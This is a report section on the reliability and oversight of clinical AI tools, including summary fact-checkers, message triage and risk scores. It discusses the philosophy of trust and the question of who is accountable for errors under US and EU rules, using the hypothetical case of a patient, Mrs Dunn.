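Hospitals can't pay people to compare every summary with the patient's chart, but software can attempt it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that splits a summary into simple statements and searches the patient's notes for facts relevant to each one. A language model then classifies each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In one example, a summary said that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The checker flagged this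 because nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The checker agreed with their combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician at this task.

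That conclusion may be right overall, but it is least certain for the statements that matter most, which are those the record may not support. Most statements in a summary are supported, and clinicians readily agree about them. When at least one clinician thought the record did not support a statement, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Selecting statements that someone objected to is bound to lower agreement, but agreement this low still leaves an uncertain standard for judging whether a checker catches errors.

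Like the last step of MedAgentBrief, VeriFact checks only the statements a summary makes, so it can't find omissions.

Chen and colleagues gave RAEC (Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking), the Stanford checker that uses similar past messages, only some details from the chart, while the physician who judged its work could use everything available. RAEC flagged 36 of 100 drafts and the physician flagged 57. When judged only on identifying the right broad type of error, RAEC caught 64% of the errors the physician found, and 60% of its own error reports were correct.

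The checker also reported communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician did, but clinical reasoning problems in only 36, compared with the physician's 54. Clinics that used such a checker would still need people to look for clinical errors, and those people could waste time on complaints about wording.

The checker may also have the same blind spots as the software that wrote the text. In the VeriFact study, the same language model wrote the AI summaries and judged them, with different instructions for each job. If a model misreads an abbreviation while writing, it may misread it again while checking. Suppose that 40 of a tool's 100 errors come from misreadings that its checker repeats. Even if the checker catches 90% of the other 60, it catches only 54 of the 100. Testing the checker on errors that researchers planted could miss this problem completely, so hospitals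 should test it on mistakes that their own tool has made.

A different kind of check reduces the overlap. For example, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* uses automatic checks that follow fixed rules and need no language model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) use exact matching for items such as dates and serial numbers, and a measure of similarity in meaning for ordinary sentences. Their system detected over 83% of fabricated items and 72% of fabricated sentences. But they tested it on reports about damaged medical devices, and patients' notes are probably messier.

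Rules can even catch some omissions. A program could require every medicine on the admission list to appear in the summary as continued, changed or stopped. This would have worked for Mrs Dunn if somebody had entered her aspirin on that list, but it appeared only in the cardiologist's note.

Checkers need monitoring too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends running them silently first, then keeping logs, recording their versions and retesting them periodically. An update to a checker's language model could change what it flags even if the summaries stayed the same.

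### How many hospitals do this

In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 65% used predictive models. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that 61% tested their models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% tested them for bias. According to MedTech Dive, these are percentages of the hospitals that used models, so only about 40% of all the hospitals surveyed both used models and tested their accuracy locally.

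Use had risen to 71% of hospitals by 2024. According to ONC, the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The earlier figures of 61% and 44% are close to ONC's for 2023, so they probably used the same standard. ONC also reported 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias in 2024, but those figures include hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models, so comparing them with the earlier ones would overstate the improvement.

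ONC also asked for the first time about monitoring after launch. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 58% monitored all or most of their models and 20% monitored some or a few. At another 18%, the respondent didn't know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

The survey gives little idea of what this monitoring involves. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions described improvised methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that they had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then started with an annual check. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse, so organisations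 have limited research to guide them.

Audits are especially hard for small clinics. The number of messages someone must read depends mainly on how rare the misses are, so a clinic with 1,000 routine messages a month needs about the same sample size, 1,350, as a clinic with 100,000. Small clinics that use the same triage software could split the reading to learn how often it misses an urgent message. Each would still have to check its own data path, because an audit at one clinic can't show whether laboratory results are reaching the model at another.

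## When relying on an unseen process is reasonable

A silent trial or an audit can show how often a tool is wrong, but an error rate alone doesn't settle whether a clinician should act on a particular output. Philosophers have long studied how far people should believe experts whose reasoning they can't check, and much of what they say also applies to clinical software.

### Reliance, trust and luck

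Relying on something means acting as if it will do what you expect. Trust seems to involve more. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) describes a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans a burglary around her habit. The thief relies on her to go out, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. When a man in severe pain turns to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years, he does trust that doctor.

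Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Annette Baier thought it was the other person's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with an alarm clock, whose owner can be disappointed when it breaks but not betrayed. Russell Hardin thought it was a belief that the other person takes your interests into account because they are yours. Others say that relying on people means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. Hatherley argues that software can't be trusted on any of these accounts, however reliable it is, because it has no motives and can't bear obligations.

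Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that trusting a medical AI can mean relying on it with little monitoring or control. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar proposal by Philip Nickel, in which trusting an AI means giving it discretion to answer medically important questions. Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate continues. In a clinic, nurses who read only the messages that triage software flags have given it discretion over the rest, and they need a good reason for that whether or not anyone calls it trust.

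The distinction matters more to Mrs Dunn's family doctor, who reads the signed discharge summary trusting that the junior doctor considered what the next clinician needs to know. A summary that mentions no medicines to stop therefore suggests that there were none. But software chose the contents, and a family doctor who knew that would have less reason to draw this conclusion.

Whether reliance was reasonable also depends on what the clinician knew or could have found out at the time, not on how the case turned out. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds, and that an unlikely outcome can follow a well-supported forecast. Suppose Mrs Dunn stops bleeding without treatment and never returns to hospital. Her 12% risk score will look fine in any later review, although the software calculated it without her blood result. A doctor who acts on a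 result from a well-run laboratory, on the other hand, has acted reasonably even if a very rare fault made the result wrong.

### The argument from known reliability

The case for relying on an unseen process has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clinicians already depend, quite reasonably, on processes they can't inspect.
2. Known reliability makes this reasonable, and inspection isn't necessary.
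3. Hospitals can find out how reliable an AI tool is.
4. So clinicians can reasonably rely on a tool of known reliability without seeing how it produced its output.

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the classic defence of the first premise. A person can have good reason to believe something without having evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else does. Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists took perhaps 50 person-years to collect the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. People who refused to believe anything they hadn't checked would have cruder, less well-tested beliefs than people who deferred to others. So would a family doctor who tried to repeat every hospital investigation.

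Hardwig adds that a chain of deference is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Mrs Dunn's summary fails this requirement. The family doctor relied on the junior doctor's signature for the belief that Mrs Dunn had no medicines to stop. The junior doctor relied on the draft, which mentioned none because the software had left out a line. The cardiologist, who had the evidence, believed the opposite. The chain therefore gave the family doctor's belief no real support. The family doctor may still have been reasonable, because Hardwig accepts that people can have good reasons to defer to someone who turns out to be wrong.

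(Hardwig also says that second-hand reasons aren't evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that they are. Either way, the strength of the family doctor's belief depends on what happened further up the chain.)

Doctors have often had good reason to use treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies people's moods is still uncertain. Trusting an explanation has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

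Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, turn this into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Four kinds of evidence indicate reliability:

- checks against known solutions and real data
- tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
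- the judgement of experts

They also argue that software for explaining a model doesn't remove the need for such evidence, because somebody needs a reason to believe the explaining software too. This is a good argument about complex models, but it is weaker for a simple one like Mrs Dunn's readmission score, where anyone can read the weights and repeat the sum.

Some writers go further and call a preference for interpretable tools over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer tools they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. That is a fair practical point, since an accurate tool doesn't help if clinicians won't use it. But it doesn't show that relying on a tool is more reasonable when clinicians can interpret it.

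A weakness of reliabilism is that its formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be right than those of an unreliable process that has been right by luck. GPT-5.5 did better than luck on the Medicaid messages, but it missed far too many hazards for anyone to leave the unflagged messages unread. A claim that a system is reliable therefore needs to include a figure for its reliability and the purpose for which it is reliable enough.

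### How a clinician could know

The third premise says that hospitals can find out how reliable a tool is, but the clinician using it may not know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that non-experts can use to choose between experts. Each has a rough counterpart for software:

| Evidence about an expert | Counterpart for a clinical tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's arguments | Explanations and citations beside the output | They can look convincing when the output is wrong |
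| Agreement from other experts | A signature, another document or a second tool | The second source may only repeat the first |
| Ratings and credentials | Approval by a hospital committee | Staff rarely see what the committee tested |
| Interests and biases | Who paid for the accuracy study | They don't show how large the error is |
| Track record | Results on the hospital's own patients | Clinicians often can't get them |

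Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five. Non-experts can use it because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Most people can't work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see for themselves. Predictions of missed appointments can be checked within hours, but an omitted instruction about aspirin may never become apparent.

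Information about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman's analysis of agreement is especially useful for judging a doctor's signature. A second person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first source is right than when it is wrong. For a draft summary, the calculation is:

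odds that it is complete, after signing = odds before × (chance of signing a complete draft ÷ chance of signing an incomplete one)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of draft summaries are complete. A junior doctor signs 98% of the complete drafts and 90% of the incomplete ones without changing them. The chance that a signed summary is complete is then 90.7%, up from 90% before review. If the doctor noticed more omissions and signed only 30% of the incomplete drafts, the chance would be about 97%, but the receiver would see the same signature.

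### A laboratory result

Doctors act on laboratory results every day without watching anyone run the test. This is reasonable because laboratories measure control samples with known values alongside patients' blood. In proficiency testing, an outside body also sends samples whose values the laboratory doesn't know and checks its answers. If a result looks wrong, the doctor can phone someone responsible for it.

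Zabolotnii and colleagues, some of whom work at the company healthPrecision, want clinical AI to meet the same standard. They would borrow three ideas from the science of measurement: calibration, a stated uncertainty, and traceability, which links a measurement to a reference standard. This is probably the best model available, but it doesn't fit a risk score completely. If a doctor doubts Mrs Dunn's haemoglobin of 8.5, the laboratory can measure the same blood again, but nobody can remeasure her 12% risk. She will either return to hospital or not, and neither outcome will show whether 12% was right, so the score can only be checked against the outcomes of many patients with similar scores.

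A laboratory's checks also don't cover every step between the blood sample and the clinician. The laboratory near Mrs Dunn's home measured her blood correctly, but the result never reached the risk model. The laboratory comparison would justify relying on the score only if the hospital had tested everything between the sample and the screen.

### A colleague's verbal handover

A tired colleague describing a patient at the end of a shift is much less reliable than a laboratory. Colleagues forget things, and few hospitals regularly compare what they say with the record. If measured reliability were the only thing that made reliance reasonable, clinicians would have to prefer any well-tested summary to a conversation.

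But the person taking over can ask questions. A doctor who hears that Mrs Dunn is starting an anticoagulant can ask whether she takes anything else that affects bleeding. A colleague who doesn't know can say so and look it up. The second premise is therefore incomplete, because relying on a fairly unreliable source can be reasonable if its errors are easy to find before they matter.

Some software can now also answer questions about a patient's record. This would help a receiver who knew what to ask, as long as the software could read the cardiologist's note. But quick, smooth answers would be a poor guide to accuracy, because language models produce them whether or not the answer is right. Goldman warns that such replies are weak evidence of a speaker's expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce them.

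### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Clinicians have relied on it for decades to notice falling oxygen levels without taking blood. But it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Comparisons with blood samples in US hospitals, published in 2020, showed that it missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Small studies had reported the problem some 30 years earlier.

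This is the most troubling of the three cases because the argument from known reliability seemed to apply so well. The device had a long record of success and good average accuracy. A nurse could not have told from a reading of 94% that the true figure was much lower, and one who had never heard of the problem was probably reasonable to believe the reading. Manufacturers and regulators have a weaker excuse because they could have tested the device properly on people with darker skin.

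Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an older mistake with the same origin. Doctors investigating sudden infant deaths had based their idea of a normal thymus, a gland in the chest, on the bodies of infants from poor families. Illness and malnutrition had shrunk those infants' glands, so healthy ones looked enlarged. Doctors concluded that large glands were blocking babies' airways and treated the babies with radiation, which raised the risk of thyroid and breast cancer in thousands of patients. Their experience and their plausible explanation were both based on an unrepresentative sample.

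Hospitals could keep using their oximeters after learning of the error, because a doctor who understands it can be more suspicious of a borderline reading in a patient with dark skin and take an arterial blood sample.

### Objections to the argument

**A tool may be less reliable at a later time or in a different hospital.** In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that correctly learns to suspect serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the risk falls, the model may then overestimate how serious cancers in that area are, leading some patients to have unnecessary surgery. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer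 centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

Local testing answers much of this objection, but its results go out of date. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A hospital's test results therefore apply to the version of the tool it tested and to its patients and data at the time.

**The average may hide a higher miss rate in this patient's group.** Suppose a device misses 4% of dangerous cases in one group and 12% in another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the dangerous cases, the overall figure is 4.8%, which looks reassuringly close to 4%.

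Hospitals can test a tool on each patient group separately, but the samples soon become small. If a triage tool catches 18 of 20 urgent messages from patients who write in Spanish, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99%. Each patient also belongs to many groups. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a patient can match the tested population on every recorded feature and still differ from it in other ways.

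Nobody can test every group, so it makes sense to start with differences that could affect how the tool gets or reads its data. Skin colour can affect the readings of a device that shines light through skin, and writing style can affect how software reads messages. A hospital could check its readmission model separately for women, older people and patients on anticoagulants and still miss the problem with Mrs Dunn's score, because the relevant difference is which laboratory tested her blood.

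Most nurses have never seen a validation study of the software they use. By Hardwig's argument, a nurse can still have good reason to believe that the hospital has good reason to rely on the tool. This works if somebody at the hospital tested it. Hardwig also says that rational deference becomes impossible when people can't find out who the experts are. A nurse who can't learn whether anyone tested the triage software is in much the same position.

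A hospital's decision to buy a tool is weak evidence that it works, as the wide adoption of Epic's first sepsis model showed. Clinicians could judge the tool better from a short note beside the output that gives the date of the last local test, the share of cases missed and any data the tool doesn't receive.

Durán and Jongsma ask for more than this in *Response to our reviewers*, writing that physicians should at least be able to understand the input data and its quality. This is a concession from defenders of black-box tools, because a clinician who sees only the output can't assess the quality of its data. A note about the usual inputs would meet only part of the requirement, since it would tell the care manager that the score uses haemoglobin but not that Mrs Dunn's result was missing.

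Patients are owed more than software that is usually right. If Mrs Dunn bleeds badly, the software's accuracy for most people will be little comfort to her. In an example from Janhonen and colleagues, an algorithm classifies a patient who can't walk on level ground as fit to go home with physiotherapy. The patient's building has stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. The recommendation may be sound for other patients with the same record, but asking this patient one question would have shown that it was wrong.

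Even when an algorithm is reliable, the clinician must still decide how to act on its output. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable algorithm that detects a raised risk of serious infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

Doctors can't avoid relying on odds by ignoring software, because their own judgement is also right only some of the time. If they reject a tool that would have helped, other patients suffer. So the duty to Mrs Dunn can't require certainty. But even when a tool is accurate on average, the duty can require a clinician to look for information about her in particular if a mistake would be serious and looking is easy, such as when it takes only a phone call.

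### Five conditions

The three cases and the objections suggest five conditions for relying on an output from an unseen process.

The first is local evidence. Someone must have tested the tool recently on the hospital's own patients, with live data, and in the way clinicians now use it. The laboratory case shows why the test must cover the whole data path. How well the tool must perform depends on what the reviewer can assess. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if no clinician could assess a recommendation in the time available, the tool is making the decision, even if the vendor calls it "decision support". A hospital whose reviewers see only the output should therefore ask whether the tool would be safe with almost no review.

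Clinicians also need to know how the tool fails. If they know that an oximeter reads too high on dark skin, they know which readings to doubt, which they couldn't learn from an overall error rate.

The third condition is that the clinician can check the source when the stakes are high, whether that is the record, the colleague who saw the patient, or the patient. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on findings where an error would be most dangerous. Suppose, for example, that 2% of summaries for patients newly on an anticoagulant fail to list a medicine the patient should stop, and that a five-minute call to the patient catches 90% of these omissions. A practice that called all such patients would spend about four and a half hours on the phone for each omission it found. That would be excessive for a missing note about dry skin but seems worthwhile for a mistake that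 can cause a serious bleed.

Mukundan and colleagues offer a useful test for when someone needs to look for more information. If the evidence supports only a range of values, the planned action should be justified throughout that range. Suppose the hospital phones every patient with a risk above 20%. Without a haemoglobin result, Mrs Dunn's risk could be anywhere from 7% to 33%, so somebody has to find the result before leaving her off the list. If the range were 7% to 15%, the hospital could leave her off without finding it.

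A fallback protects the patient when the output is wrong and nobody notices. A clinic could make sure staff read every routine message by the next morning. A hospital could tell everyone who starts an anticoagulant to seek urgent help for dark stools, whatever happens to their portal message.

The last condition is a comparison with what would happen without the tool. London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make predictions and underestimate statistical methods. Clinicians who judge a score against their impression of their own skill will therefore tend to reject it too readily. They need a comparison based on measured performance, such as the ones between AI-written and doctor-written summaries.

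These conditions can partly make up for one another. An emergency doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only an AI-written summary from a hospital that never tested its software. It would still be reasonable to act on a line saying that the patient takes an anticoagulant, because the doctor has no other source. If the patient's daughter arrives, the doctor should ask her. A family doctor who has time to check by phone has much less excuse for relying on the same summary.

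### Mrs Dunn's three outputs

Suppose each of the three tools in Mrs Dunn's case did well in local tests. What each clinician can reasonably rely on still differs:

| Output and user | Reasonable to rely on it for | Not reasonable to rely on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Triage label, nurse | Grouping similar requests | Leaving an unflagged message unread for days |
| Risk score, care manager | Choosing whom to phone first | Dropping a worry about a patient |
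| Discharge summary, junior doctor who signs it | Wording and minor details | Which medicines to start, stop or continue |
| Discharge summary, family doctor | What it says about the new anticoagulant | Its silence about other medicines |

The nurse can check the source most easily, since opening Mrs Dunn's message takes seconds. But the label gives the nurse no reason to open it before the others, so the clinic's backup checks matter more than the nurse's vigilance. If the clinic reads every message by the next morning and regularly samples the routine queue, the nurse can reasonably work in the order the software suggests. But if unflagged messages sometimes wait three days, the nurse is relying on the software never to miss a bleed, which no test has shown it can do.

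The care manager could find the haemoglobin result in Mrs Dunn's electronic record but has no indication that the score was calculated without it. Goldman gives the example of a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed, hears someone describe the passing traffic and reasonably believes the description. Once he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, he no longer has any reason to believe it. The care manager is like the man before he opens his eyes, and may be reasonable in using the score to order a list of phone calls while unaware of the missing input. It is less reasonable for the hospital to display the score without a warning, because it could have found out that results from that laboratory were missing.

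The discharge summary's author should meet a stricter standard than its receiver. The junior doctor could open the cardiologist's note, and a new anticoagulant is an obvious reason to check a patient's other medicines. Even with an excellent error rate, it would be unreasonable to skip such a quick check when the possible harm is so serious. The same doctor could reasonably leave the software's description of a routine scan unchecked.

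The family doctor can't open the note and has some reason to believe that a colleague checked the summary. The doctor can reasonably accept that Mrs Dunn started an anticoagulant, since software is much less likely to invent a drug that fits the rest of the summary than to leave out a line about another one, and her tablets will confirm it. The summary gives no instructions about other medicines, but the doctor can be less confident that the note gave none. The doctor can ask Mrs Dunn what else she takes, and she would probably mention the aspirin. If she doesn't answer the phone, the doctor could leave the anticoagulant as it is, try her again that day, and look for a recent blood count before assuming that nothing else needed to change.

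## Who answers for an error the reviewer could not see

Suppose nobody reaches Mrs Dunn by phone and she bleeds badly. The only name on the discharge summary is that of the junior doctor who signed it. Hospitals commonly have software draft text or make recommendations, and hold the clinician who approves the output responsible for its content. This gives patients someone to hold to account. But it also lets the hospital and the vendor call the tool safe because a professional checks it, even if that professional had no way to find the error.

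### Blame and the chance to detect

People usually deserve blame for missing something only if they had a real chance of noticing it. A reviewer has no such chance when nothing they can see conflicts with the error. By this argument, Mrs Dunn's family doctor isn't at fault for not noticing that a line about aspirin was missing.

To have a real chance of catching an error, a doctor also needs time as well as access to the records. A doctor with a few minutes per summary could check any one statement but not all of them. Whoever set the schedule shares the blame for errors in the statements the doctor didn't have time to check.

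The usual reply is that a doctor who signs a draft has also chosen to rely on it. A driver in thick fog can't see the car stopped ahead, but knows they can't see and still chooses how fast to drive, so not seeing the car is a poor excuse. Likewise, a doctor who signs a draft without checking it may be at fault for signing, even if nobody could have spotted the error by reading the draft.

Clinicians seem answerable for an error they could not see only if they knew their view was limited and could have acted more cautiously. The junior doctor knew that the draft was a selection from a longer record and could have opened the cardiologist's note. The care manager had no sign that a blood result was missing. The triage nurse knew that labels are sometimes wrong, but may have had instructions to work in label order. The organisations that run the tools have the weakest excuse, because they chose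 the triage cutoff, decided how much time staff had and could have tested the data path.

Mukundan and colleagues would require organisations to put this choice in writing in a "Validity Case". The organisation would state the claim it draws from an output, the evidence for that claim, the limits of its use, and what will follow if the justification fails, such as a narrower use or a review of past decisions. A hospital that had to write "a low score means this patient needs no call" would at least have to ask what happens when a test result is missing.

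Someone can also have duties after an error without being to blame for it. Even a blameless junior doctor should tell Mrs Dunn what happened and correct the summary.

### The independent-review test

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a tool helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets them:

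1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

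Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. Hospitals may still use it, but the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it doesn't meet the criterion because clinicians can't tell which inputs it used, which variables mattered most or whether the results would apply to their own patients.

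Urgent uses also fail, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency revised the guidance twice in January 2026. According to National Law Review, the first revision moved most of the discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The second, on 29 January, made a minor correction to match.

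The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Its examples still give a fair idea of where the tools in this report would fall:

| Tool | Related example in the guidance | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis | Device |
| 30-day readmission score | Long-term cardiovascular risk (not a focus of oversight); risk in the next 24 hours (device) | Depends on its use and display |
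| Message triage | An algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient (device) | Unclear |
| Discharge summary | Software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers | Exempt if the author can check it |

Mrs Dunn's readmission score seems closer to the long-term example, because it looks 30 days ahead and the care manager uses it to order phone calls. But the FDA also treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily readings as a device, so many similar tools could be classified either way. The score's display is a clearer problem because it showed 12% without indicating that haemoglobin was missing, and the FDA wants that kind of gap disclosed in the output.

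Triage labels are harder to classify. US law separately exempts software for administrative support, such as scheduling, and a label that only sends refill requests to a pharmacist looks administrative. A label that determines whether anyone reads a message about dark stools tonight looks more like an urgent clinical decision. The nurse can easily review the basis for a label by reading the message, but when the software doesn't flag a message, the nurse has no recommendation to review.

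The discharge summary tool probably passes the test because its intended user, the junior doctor, can open the chart. The family doctor gets the same summary without the chart. A tool can therefore pass because the person who signs its output can check it, even if the person who relies on that output cannot.

The test also depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians check its output, and the experiment with faulty draft replies suggests that they may not. Exempting a tool because a clinician can check it makes sense only if clinicians usually do. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, says that no federal safeguard currently vets AI note-taking software (HealthDay, 2026), which produces text that later clinicians rely on in much the same way.

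### The disappearing model card

Since January 2025, a second federal rule has required developers of certified record systems that include a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known risks, and how well it performed in testing (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC, the federal health IT office, urged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" (*DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, 2024).

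A year later, the same office proposed to drop the requirement. It published the final rule, known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. ONC kept many other requirements it had planned to remove, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) confirms that the rule drops both the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, and developers must comply until then.

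ONC's main reason is that clinicians rarely opened the cards. It also argues that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Some companies agree with the changes. The general counsel of Abridge, which makes note-taking software, told HealthDay that the company broadly supports them as a "necessary modernization".

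Hospitals and doctors mostly objected to the proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that it drew more than 6,400 comments, and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Some commenters argued that the cards were really meant for the hospital staff who choose and oversee tools, so it mattered little that clinicians on the wards didn't open them.

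That last argument is persuasive. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool can use a description of its training data, even if a nurse in the middle of a shift can't do much with it. From a card that named the predicted outcome, a committee could have learned that the care-management score predicted cost instead of need. ONC's argument about the FDA is weaker, because many decision-support tools are exempt from FDA review.

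The cards describe a model in general, though, so even a perfect card would not have shown that Mrs Dunn's haemoglobin was missing. Some of the same information may also remain available without them. The FDA recommends that vendors describe a tool's inputs, development and testing, so vendors that want to keep a tool exempt from device regulation still have a reason to do so.

Beyond that, hospitals will have to ask for the information in their contracts. Large systems can probably insist on it, but small clinics have little bargaining power. Neither should expect lower prices. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification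 Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, a category that includes much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

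Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, known in the Act as automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

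The second duty, to support the reviewer, may be more useful than the first. The trials with trained physicians suggest that knowing about automation bias gives little protection against it. But a nurse with two minutes per draft could reasonably argue that the hospital had not given the support Article 26 requires.

Another part of the Act, Article 10, deals with faults no overseer could see. Mukundan and colleagues point out that it covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. A developer that used the cost of care as a measure of a patient's need would have to examine that assumption before any doctor saw a score.

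These duties do not yet apply to makers of AI medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. The Act also lists triage of emergency patients as high-risk. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for that use, which the Commission proposed postponing to December 2027 at the latest. A clinic whose message triage might count as emergency triage should check which date is in force.

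### What counts as reasonable care

A US patient who sues for malpractice must usually show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have, and that this caused the harm. The software's advice doesn't set that standard. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation isn't negligent if a careful colleague would have followed it too, but relying on the software is no defence if that colleague would have checked. The same test applies to a doctor who overrides advice that turns out to be right.

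In other negligence cases, US courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of that harm, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

In the earlier example of phoning patients newly on an anticoagulant, 2% of summaries omit a medicine the patient should stop taking, and a call catches 90% of those omissions. If one omission in 20 leads to a serious bleed, and a bleed costs $50,000, each call prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $45 of harm. If the call takes five minutes of staff time costing $10, skipping it is negligent by this test. If the worst result were a $100 repeat visit, the call would prevent an average of only nine cents of harm.

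Malpractice courts generally give more weight to what clinicians customarily do. A family doctor who skipped the call might therefore avoid liability if most colleagues skip it too. Customs for using AI are still forming, so expert witnesses can easily disagree about what a careful doctor would have done.

Few courts have ruled on clinical AI, but experiments with mock jurors suggest how a jury might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

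In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a case in which a radiologist had missed a finding. Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the finding than when the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates.

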